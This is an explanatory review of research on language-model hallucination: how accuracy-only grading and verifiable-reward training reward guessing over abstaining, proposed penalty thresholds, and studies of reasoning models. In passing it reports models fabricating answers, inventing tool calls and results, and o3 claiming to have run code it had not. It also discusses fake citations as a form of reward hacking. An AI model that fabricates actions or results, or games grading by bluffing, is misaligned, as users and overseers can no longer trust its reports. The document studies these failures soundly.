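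Some misclassification happens because the model is too simple for the task. A program that predicts each word from only the two before it can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time across a sentence about a woman and the same sentence about a man. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Better models can fix these errors, but they can't work out a stranger's birthday, because birthdays follow no pattern.

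### The bound for facts seen once

For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the researchers derive a floor on the error share from how often each fact appears in training. With a probability of at least 99%,

error share ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions answered exactly once in those examples, divided by N, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

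OpenAI's preprint concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure omits the correction terms in the bound. One correction subtracts about half a percentage point because each birthday has 364 wrong dates. Another depends on the number of training examples. If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are 100 million examples, this correction subtracts another 1.5 points, and the lower bound is 18%. With one million examples, it subtracts almost 12 points, and the lower bound falls below 8%. With ten thousand, the lower bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any hallucinations.

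The number of facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how much is missing from it, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species seen only once, roughly 20% of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. In the same way, the number of birthdays that appear once indicates how often people will ask about birthdays that never appeared. A model could memorise every fact it saw, including those it saw only once, and still have to guess at the missing ones.

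The bound rests on several assumptions:

- Each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- The training data contain no errors.
- The training data consist of questions and responses, with the questions drawn from the same distribution as those the model will later face.

The researchers acknowledge that the last assumption is unrealistic, but expect error rates to be even higher without it. Calibration matters more, because a calibrated model produces "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text, and the people who wrote that text often knew facts the model hasn't learned. If the model abstained whenever it lacked a fact, its output would no longer match the text, so δ would be large and the floor on its error rate would disappear.

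The researchers therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers only what it can with a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Post-training could in principle move a model toward this behavior.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best guess has a probability p of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, a guess scores p on average. Guessing therefore scores higher than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

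Grading by accuracy can rank a model that guesses above one that abstains. Suppose two models answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 400, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 10% of them right. The model that guesses scores 64% and the one that abstains scores 60%, although the first gave 360 false answers and the second gave none.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and an abstention still scores 0, an answer earns on average

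p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model gains from answering only when its confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which is a misprint.) The model that guessed in the example would then score 640 − 3 × 360 = −440, while the model that abstained would still score 600. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

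| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

India's JEE entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and the Omniscience Index have all penalised wrong answers. The Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's preprint adds two proposals: test designers should state the threshold in the question, and they should do so in the mainstream tests that developers already care about, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench. If the threshold is unstated, a light penalty favours bolder models and a heavy one favours more cautious models, so developers have no agreed target. If it is stated,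 one model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough, which the researchers call behavioural calibration. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but this differs between users and tasks, so the researchers accept that the thresholds will be somewhat arbitrary.

The *Nature* version states the rule differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which tests whether open models follow such rules, describes it as 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering still gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than t. At t = 0.75, Moon's version of the prompt includes an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below 75% and a statement that an abstention will count as 75% correct. This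 makes the reward for admitting ignorance more visible than a penalty for wrong answers does.

### What the leading benchmarks reward

The researchers examined ten influential benchmarks to find out how common the incentive is. Eight came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields. According to OpenAI's preprint, nine of the ten use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know".

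WildBench, the exception, has a language model grade responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, an abstention could score 3 or 4 for failing to help, while a fair response that contains hallucinations could score 5 or 6. Language models used as graders can also reward bluffing in mathematics, because they sometimes mark a long but wrong answer as correct.

Humanity's Last Exam mainly scores models on accuracy. It also reports their calibration error, which compares their stated confidence with their accuracy and was above 70% for most models. But calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

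The survey is convincing about how these ten tests are graded, but the researchers chose the tests themselves, in mid-2025. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which reward caution. In one, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the right answer to who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also lists eight tests with binary grading, but all of them are among the same ten, so the list adds little independent support.

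Few of the ten tests resemble the closed-book questions on which o3 did worse than o1. SWE-bench tests whether a model can correct a computer program, and another checks whether a text follows instructions such as avoiding commas. Trying a doubtful correction is often reasonable, since the programmer can run it to see whether it works. These scores could explain why models invent birthdays only if a habit of always attempting an answer carried over from such tasks to factual recall.

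### From benchmark scores to training

Developers normally run benchmarks on a model after training it, so the scores are not training rewards. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The scores can still influence training indirectly. A developer may compare several versions of a model and keep the most accurate one, or may train on tasks with the same right-or-wrong grading as the benchmarks.

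Some evidence supports the first route. OpenAI's preprint notes that Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and that OpenAI has published results on five of the ten tests. Companies evidently care how their models do on these tests. A record of a developer rejecting a more cautious version of a model because it scored lower would be better evidence, but the preprint contains none.

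*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* extends the argument to reward models. If a reward model scores confident answers higher than abstentions, it encourages guessing during training, regardless of how anyone chooses between finished models. This would explain how models learn to guess, but only for developers whose reward models have that bias. Studies of human preferences have mostly measured whether people prefer answers that agree with them, not whether they prefer guesses to abstentions.

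*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) raises a different objection. A model may give a wrong answer because it cannot retrieve the fact, or because training has rewarded it for answering instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues name both causes in the 2025 preprint but do not separate them empirically. The 2026 paper tries to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally poor at answering both kinds, but an honest response to each looks different.

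The argument also does more to explain why hallucinations persist than why they increased. The researchers do not claim that post-training makes models less truthful overall. They cite studies in which it reduced common misconceptions and belief in conspiracy theories, and say only that some hallucinations survive and that current methods may make them worse. Right-or-wrong grading was in use well before the 2025 results. The mathematics test in the survey dates from 2021, and OpenAI published GPQA results in September 2024, seven months before it released o3. If the same incentive applied to o1 and o3, it cannot explain the difference between them unless OpenAI optimised o3 more strongly for accuracy.

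The PersonQA results are what we would expect if grading by accuracy had taught o3 to guess. Such grading would reward o3's extra right answers without penalizing its extra wrong ones, even though there were more of the wrong ones. But anything else that made o3 more likely to answer would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the scores whether grading was the cause.

Later models fit this explanation less well. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini. GPT-5.1 abstained far more on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 lost most of that improvement. Unless the pressure for accuracy quickly weakened and then strengthened again, something else must have contributed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra, which abstain much more than their predecessors, came out after AA-Omniscience had begun to penalise wrong answers. This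 fits the idea that benchmark scoring influences how models behave, but GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the same period, had a 92% error rate when not correct.

OpenAI argues that one better hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing. If that is right, a single index that penalizes wrong answers should not have changed much, and the sharp drops at Google and OpenAI need another explanation. If the index did contribute, reform may be easier than OpenAI's researchers suggest.

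### Do models follow a stated penalty?

Stating the scoring rule helps only if a model can act on it. In the *Nature* paper's case study, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Moon notes that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question.

Moon ran a more detailed test on twelve versions of four small open models, from three stages of their post-training. The 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, all twelve versions did worse than a model that always abstains. This alone does not prove that they ignored the rule, because they also lacked knowledge. When told never to abstain, they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly.

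The wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. With only the scoring rule, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. The models don't seem to have weighed the penalty, though, because raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, and they abstained less. Abstention fell by less than one percentage point with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

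Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when it needs 50% confidence should not answer it when it needs 90%. In the worst case, Moon found that 40% of a model's decisions broke this rule, assuming its confidence did not depend on the threshold.

One possible explanation is that the models did not know how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing each model its own earlier answer to one of 50 questions, the scoring rule, and a statement such as "the probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". The model then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. At 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstains when it is 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037, so they barely responded to the threshold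 even when they were told the probability.

OpenAI suggests that it may be easier for a small model to identify its limits. In its example, a model with no Māori can answer that it doesn't know the language, while one with some Māori has to estimate its confidence. Moon's models were also small, but information about their limits barely affected their behavior, which limits what OpenAI can infer from its point.

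Larger models seem to respond more to how answers are scored, though not always sensibly. According to Moon's review, Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed only 10% confidence to answer, which is probably too cautious. Wu and colleagues found that leading models refused more often as the penalty for wrong answers grew, but still fell short of the best strategy. The models did better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score. A model may therefore have the abilities it needs but not combine them unless prompted.

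Tests that tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer also need careful design. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions from which the researchers have removed the correct option. The prompt says that a right answer earns 4 points, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0.5, 1 or 2. In an ordinary test, answering would raise the expected score if the model's confidence were above 11%, 20% or 33% respectively. Here every option is wrong, so a model that detected this would abstain equally often under all three penalties. The test is therefore better at showing whether a model detects a bad question than whether it takes the size of the penalty into account.

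Moon's results are consistent with the claim that accuracy grading encourages guessing, since a model could have learned to guess during training without ever calculating a score. But they suggest that the guessing is more a fixed habit than a strategy, because a model that guessed to gain points would stop when told that it would lose them. Stating a penalty may therefore do little to reduce guessing in existing models, although it would give developers a reason to train new ones to respond to the penalty.

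Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability. Moon then withheld the answer if that probability fell below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this scored clearly better than the "I abstain" instruction. But when Moon set the conversion using TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 0.75. An external rule therefore also needs a confidence signal that stays accurate when the questions change.

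## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning raise hallucination?

Verifiable-reward training grades answers as right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining, so any incentive to guess acts on the model directly. Benchmarks graded the same way influence a model only indirectly, through its developers' choices. Several experiments on small open models have found that verifiable-reward training makes them less willing to decline questions they cannot answer. Researchers disagree about whether it also makes models worse at recalling facts, and the results depend on the test and on the model's other training.

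### How verifiable rewards could lead to false statements

In a common method of verifiable-reward training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to each question. A program gives a response 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

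Training makes the words of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

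Reinforcement learning for reasoning could raise hallucination in three ways. First, the grading program checks only the final answer. Every word of a correct response gets the same credit, so a model that reaches the right number using an invented theorem becomes more likely to invent it again. Training still discourages false steps that lead to wrong answers, and in mathematics most false steps probably do.

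Another explanation is that the model never practises abstaining. In training, "I don't know" gets no reward, just as it gets no credit on benchmarks graded by accuracy. The training questions also all have answers, so the model never sees one it should decline to answer.

The last explanation is that reasoning models may write longer responses, which contain more claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a response contains a falsehood is 10% with 10 claims and 63% with 100. This matters for research reports and other long answers. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 made more checkable claims in HalluHard when it reasoned for longer, at about the same error rate. But response length can't explain why a model would give more wrong answers to questions that ask for a single fact.

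### Li and Ng's comparison

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models of the same families. Only two of the six, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B (part of Alibaba's Qwen family), had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning. The other four were smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on examples of R1's reasoning, a method known as distillation.

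The reasoning models hallucinated more on all three tests. TruthfulQA and HalluQA, which is in Chinese, consist of open questions, and a judge model rates whether each answer is truthful. In HaluEval, the tested model picks the correct one of two answers to a question. R1 scored 8 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 on TruthfulQA, 19 lower on HaluEval and 8 lower on HalluQA. The distilled models had the largest drops. The 7B version of Qwen2.5 answered 37% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 7% for its distilled counterpart.

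Some of these scores are too low to be explained by a lack of knowledge. Random guessing on HaluEval would score about 50%, but the distilled 7B model scored 12%. Either it tended to choose the false answers or, more likely, many of its responses contained no usable choice. Li and Ng list incomplete output as one of their error types, and a response that stops before the answer is a failure but not a hallucination.

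Their results for OpenAI's models are also evidence against a rise in hallucination. The reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, by 3 points on TruthfulQA and HalluQA and by 8 on HaluEval. This is weaker evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the two models may differ in more than their reasoning training. Still, a model can learn to reason without becoming less truthful on these tests.

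Li and Ng read 200 of R1's HaluEval errors, all on questions that V3 had answered correctly. Most came from a mistake in the reasoning. In the next largest group, the reasoning was sound but the final answer contradicted it. In others, R1 reached the correct answer and then abandoned it as it continued reasoning. These errors fit the idea that training neglects intermediate steps. But the sample contains only questions on which R1 did worse, so it can't show how often reasoning led R1 to a correct answer where V3 was wrong.

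### Why a right-or-wrong reward might cause errors

Li and Ng also offer a theoretical account, which has three parts. The first concerns noise. If p is the probability of a correct response and g is the update that such a response produces, the variance of the updates is about

p(1 − p) × |g|²

This variance, p(1 − p), is largest when p is 50%, although Li and Ng describe it as extremely high when p is small. The noise relative to the average update, √((1 − p)/p), does grow as p falls. It is 1 when the model succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Training on very hard questions is therefore erratic, but noise alone doesn't favour false statements over true ones.

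The second part of the argument is that a model that rarely succeeds has to keep exploring, which means trying varied responses to find one that earns a reward. The probability it assigns therefore has to stay spread over many possible outputs, including false ones. Researchers call this spread "entropy". Successful training would require entropy to stay high, but actual training often lowers it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, cites several studies in which reinforcement learning reduced entropy, sometimes so far that the model stopped exploring.

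Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it towards a better answer. This explains how a confident error can survive training, but not how training would create one. A model that always replies "I don't know" would get stuck in the same way, because that reply also scores 0. The theory therefore doesn't by itself explain why models end up with falsehoods instead of abstentions.

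Li and Ng's remedy supports their view better than the theorems do. They had a verifier compare each sentence of the model's reasoning with passages from Wikipedia. Training then discouraged sentences that contradicted the passages, even in responses with a correct final answer, and encouraged supported sentences, even in failed responses. They trained on about 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B improved from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 48% to 83% on HaluEval, and from 65% to 90% on school mathematics. It also scored higher on HaluEval than the same model trained with ordinary GRPO on the same questions, so the factual questions alone do not account for the gain. Checking intermediate steps seems to help, and reinforcement learning with such checks can reduce hallucination.

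### Different results from different kinds of training

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups twelve reasoning models by how their developers trained them. Some learned from examples of long reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning, the usual sequence for leading models. Others went through only one of these stages. The next table gives the percentage of SimpleQA and TriviaQA questions answered correctly, first by a comparison model without reasoning and then by the reasoning model.

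| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
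| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning alone | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained with both stages were more accurate on both tests. The others usually lost accuracy, and two of the three models trained with reinforcement learning alone lost 20 points or more on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues conclude that training with both stages in sequence generally reduces hallucination and that either stage alone increases it.

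Their measure does not fully support this conclusion, because accuracy does not distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention. OpenAI's o3 was more accurate than o1 on both SimpleQA and PersonQA, so by this measure it hallucinated less, yet it gave more wrong answers on both. Conversely, some of the lost accuracy may not come from false answers. When asked about a line from the series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated the same invented quotation in its reasoning until it ran out of space, and never gave an answer.

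Yao and colleagues call this flaw repetition and found it in 18% of DeepMath-Zero's errors on SimpleQA, compared with 6% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages. In another 5% of DeepMath-Zero's errors, the final answer did not match the reasoning. A distilled Qwen model made the same kind of mistake when asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, settling on the reference answer, Freddie Keppard, in its reasoning but then naming Fred Hager. Together, these two problems appear in less than a quarter of DeepMath-Zero's errors, so most of them need another explanation.

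Simple forgetting is an unlikely explanation. DeepMath-Zero's parameters barely differed from its base model's, while GLM-4-Z1-32B's had changed almost 300 times as much on average, yet only GLM became more accurate. The size of a change doesn't show what it affected, but such a small change probably altered how DeepMath-Zero used its knowledge more than it erased that knowledge.

Yao and colleagues also suspected that one-stage training makes a model lose internal information about uncertainty. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. Nine of the ten probe accuracies they report match the models' own TriviaQA scores to the decimal. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree so exactly, so these figures should not count as evidence until someone repeats the experiment.

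### Why the two studies disagree

The studies mostly agree on distilled models. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were distilled, and Yao and colleagues also found that distillation tended to lower accuracy. The studies conflict mainly over DeepSeek-R1, which both compared with DeepSeek-V3.

| Test | What the model has to do | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 53.0 | 45.2 | Li and Ng |
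| HaluEval | Pick the correct one of two answers | 70.6 | 51.8 | Li and Ng |
| HalluQA | Answer questions in Chinese truthfully | 59.1 | 51.1 | Li and Ng |
| SimpleQA | Recall an obscure fact | 23.8 | 28.5 | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Recall a general-knowledge fact | 76.8 | 79.0 | Yao and colleagues |

R1 did better when it had to recall a fact and worse when it had to reject a tempting falsehood. It also gave fewer wrong answers than the original V3 on AA-Omniscience, another test of recall. Long reasoning may help a model find a half-remembered name but also give it more chances to reach a false conclusion. Differences in prompts, sampling and judges could also contribute. For example, Li and Ng required answers in a fixed format and sampled them with considerable randomness.

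Neither study isolates reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues compared R1 with the finished assistant V3 because the base model was too expensive to run. They compared Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, which measures the effect of reasoning before answering, not the effect of the training that taught the model to reason. GLM-4-Z1-9B's comparison model was not its starting point either. The models trained with reinforcement learning alone came from different developers, who generally use such models as an intermediate step rather than as products. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment, in which researchers do the training themselves, could settle the question.

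Hu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Yao's study, judge that reasoning models do seem to hallucinate more, but consider it still open to debate whether this is true of models that went through the full training sequence. For facts recalled from memory, the evidence so far leans against a general increase.

### Unanswerable mathematics problems

Abstention is easier to study in a controlled way, because researchers can train a small model and test it before and after. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and then tested them on problems with no answer.

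To make such problems, they had OpenAI's o3-mini alter ordinary ones, for example by deleting a condition. In one problem, consecutive positive integers are written on a blackboard, one is erased, and the rest average 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The altered version omits that the integers start at 1, so many answers are possible. After ordinary training, a model answered 37 on the assumption that there were 18 integers. The researchers checked all 246 problems in this test by hand. They also used 600 unanswerable word problems written by people and 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

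All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, refused to answer 30% of the human-written problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the three tests, the trained models' refusal rates ranged from 0% to 16%, even though the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

However, the models rarely refused even before reinforcement learning lowered the rate further. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final answer counted as a refusal, so a response that correctly pointed out the missing condition in other words would have counted as a failure. Some of the decline could therefore be a change in wording.

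Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct then declined 85% of the human-written problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on mathematics. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not suppress abstention by itself, and that the loss comes from the training questions and rewards.

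### Invented tools

If mathematics training teaches a model always to produce an answer, the habit might carry over to other tasks. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests for this habit with requests that require a tool, such as asking for the current time in a particular village. In one version of the test, the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The test covers 296 tools, and none of the requests can succeed, so the model should always decline. A model that makes up a clock function and reports the time the function supposedly returned has fabricated both an action and a result.

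Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. As the model got better at mathematics, it invented or misused tools more often in both versions of the test. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that reasoning training in one field can cause fabrication in another, though the result is for a single small model.

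Training on tool use had a larger effect. The table shows how often the model failed to decline, in percent, and its score on the task it was trained for.

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Tool use without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Tool use with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

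The two trained versions had the same data, rewards and settings, so Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the version that reasoned also improved its task score by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other version. It may have invented more tools because it had become more practised at calling them, rather than because it wrote out its reasoning. Comparing the two versions at the same task score would help separate these explanations.

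The test with an irrelevant tool is also less convincing than the test with no tool. Its prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think first and then call a function, which encourages the behaviour counted as a failure. A model that uses a calculator for a weather question has also chosen a poor tool, but it hasn't necessarily stated anything false.

Switching on reasoning in existing models had smaller effects. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B's failure rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% and Qwen3-32B's from 5.1% to 8.8%. Even with reasoning on, both models failed far less often than the older Qwen2.5 model, so a model can reason before it answers and still usually decline.

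Yin and colleagues suggest that training damages the model's internal handling of tool requests. After the mathematics training, the model's internal activity changed much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, where it remained close to the original. They acknowledge that this does not establish a cause. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper without new experiments, gives a simpler interpretation, that the model learned to answer every time because declining was never rewarded, and did the same when it needed a tool it did not have. Shi and colleagues' results favour this interpretation, since rewarding refusals in mathematics also restored them elsewhere. The two accounts are compatible, though, because a new behaviour must involve some change inside the model.

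### Evidence from newer models

The largest comparison from 2026 is in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues. They tested a reasoning version and an ordinary instruction-following version from each of six families of open models, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from each of two collections, one with mathematics problems that lack a necessary quantity and one with many kinds of unanswerable question. Both collections also include answerable questions. They used a judge model to identify any form of abstention, including a request for clarification, which is a broader definition than the one in Shi and colleagues' study.

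The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruction-following models showed the opposite pattern overall, although it came from four of the six pairs. The prompt had told the models to abstain if information was missing. The reasoning models often noticed the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on, so at least some of their failures came after they had recognised the problem.

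Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training. Their results are consistent with that, but the two versions in a pair may also differ in other parts of their post-training, and one of the reasoning models was a distilled Llama. Their comparison excludes the much larger commercial models whose abstention rates changed sharply in 2026.

### What could explain o3

None of these studies examined the questions or rewards that OpenAI used to train o3, so any explanation of o3's results is conjecture. OpenAI's explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall, describes the change but doesn't identify its cause. Reasoning training alone can't explain it either, because o1 is also a reasoning model and hallucinated less than GPT-4o on PersonQA. The training of o1 and o3 must have differed in some other way, such as the amount of reinforcement learning, the mix of questions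 or the reward for abstaining.

Of the proposed mechanisms, a lack of practice at abstaining best fits the PersonQA results. On the likely reading of OpenAI's figures, o3 abstained much less often than o1, and Shi and colleagues produced a change in the same direction in small models. Yao and colleagues found that accuracy fell after reinforcement learning alone, which fits poorly because o3 answered more questions correctly than o1. PersonQA grades only answers, so it can't show whether o3 also made more false intermediate steps.

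Yin and colleagues' results suggest a possible reason why o3 claimed to have run code when it had not, as Transluce found. If o3 had practised using tools during training, it might have kept describing their use when it had none, as the small Qwen model did. Nobody has tested this by comparing versions of o3 from before and after such training.

Later OpenAI models show that the decline in abstention can be reversed. Of two small reasoning models tested on SimpleQA, o4-mini abstained on almost none of the questions and the later gpt-5-thinking-mini on about half. If reinforcement learning did make o3 and o4-mini more inclined to guess, OpenAI counteracted that effect within a generation in a model that still reasons.

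## Do models lose track of what they know, or only stop saying so?

Training that rewards answers over abstentions could go wrong in two ways. A model might lose any internal signal of which answers are doubtful, so that it could not withhold them even when told to. It would then have to learn which answers are doubtful or look up the answer. Or the model might keep the signal but answer anyway, in which case developers could train it to use the signal.

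### Measuring confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 60 of them are right. A calibrated model would have got 80 right, so this one is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

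ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

If the same model also gives 100 answers at 50% confidence and gets 45 right, the second gap is 5 points and the ECE is 12.5 points, or 0.125.

A model can have a low ECE and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to withhold. AUROC measures that ability. Here, it is how often a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A model that gives its right answers 99% confidence and its wrong ones 95% is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is perfect, and a program could remove every error by withholding answers below 97%.

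If a model has lost track of what it knows, its AUROC should be near chance (0.5) however researchers measure its confidence. If it has only stopped expressing uncertainty, at least one measure of its confidence should still separate right answers from wrong ones.

There are three common ways to test whether a model keeps track of what it knows. The first uses token probabilities, which the model assigns to the pieces of text in its answer. These are often unavailable for commercial models, and they are split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". The second uses stated confidence, a number the model gives when asked. This works with any chatbot, but training can distort the number like any other output. The third applies a probe to the model's internal activations, which are its activity as it processes a question. A probe may find information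 that the model does not use.

### Early evidence that the signal exists

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, because the models chose that option too rarely.

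The researchers then had the models judge their own answers to open questions. Answers that a model rated more than 50% likely to be true were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. On short questions, the judgments improved when the model first saw five of its own attempts.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share that were correct as the target. On new trivia questions, the largest model's AUROC was 0.86. Without further training, its AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic but 0.69 on programming, 0.62 on school mathematics and 0.61 on completing stories. Its predictions were also poorly calibrated on these tasks, mostly because it was underconfident.

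To check whether such a model had only learned which questions are hard in general, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so at least part of what each had learned was about its own knowledge.

Kadavath and colleagues found that the models looked very overconfident after RLHF, but a single adjustment, temperature scaling, largely fixed this on three tests. Temperature scaling flattens the token probabilities without changing their order. At the temperature they used, 2.5, a 99% to 1% split between two options becomes 86% to 14%, and a 90% to 10% split becomes 71% to 29%. RLHF had evidently exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the information behind it. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment could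 not repair.

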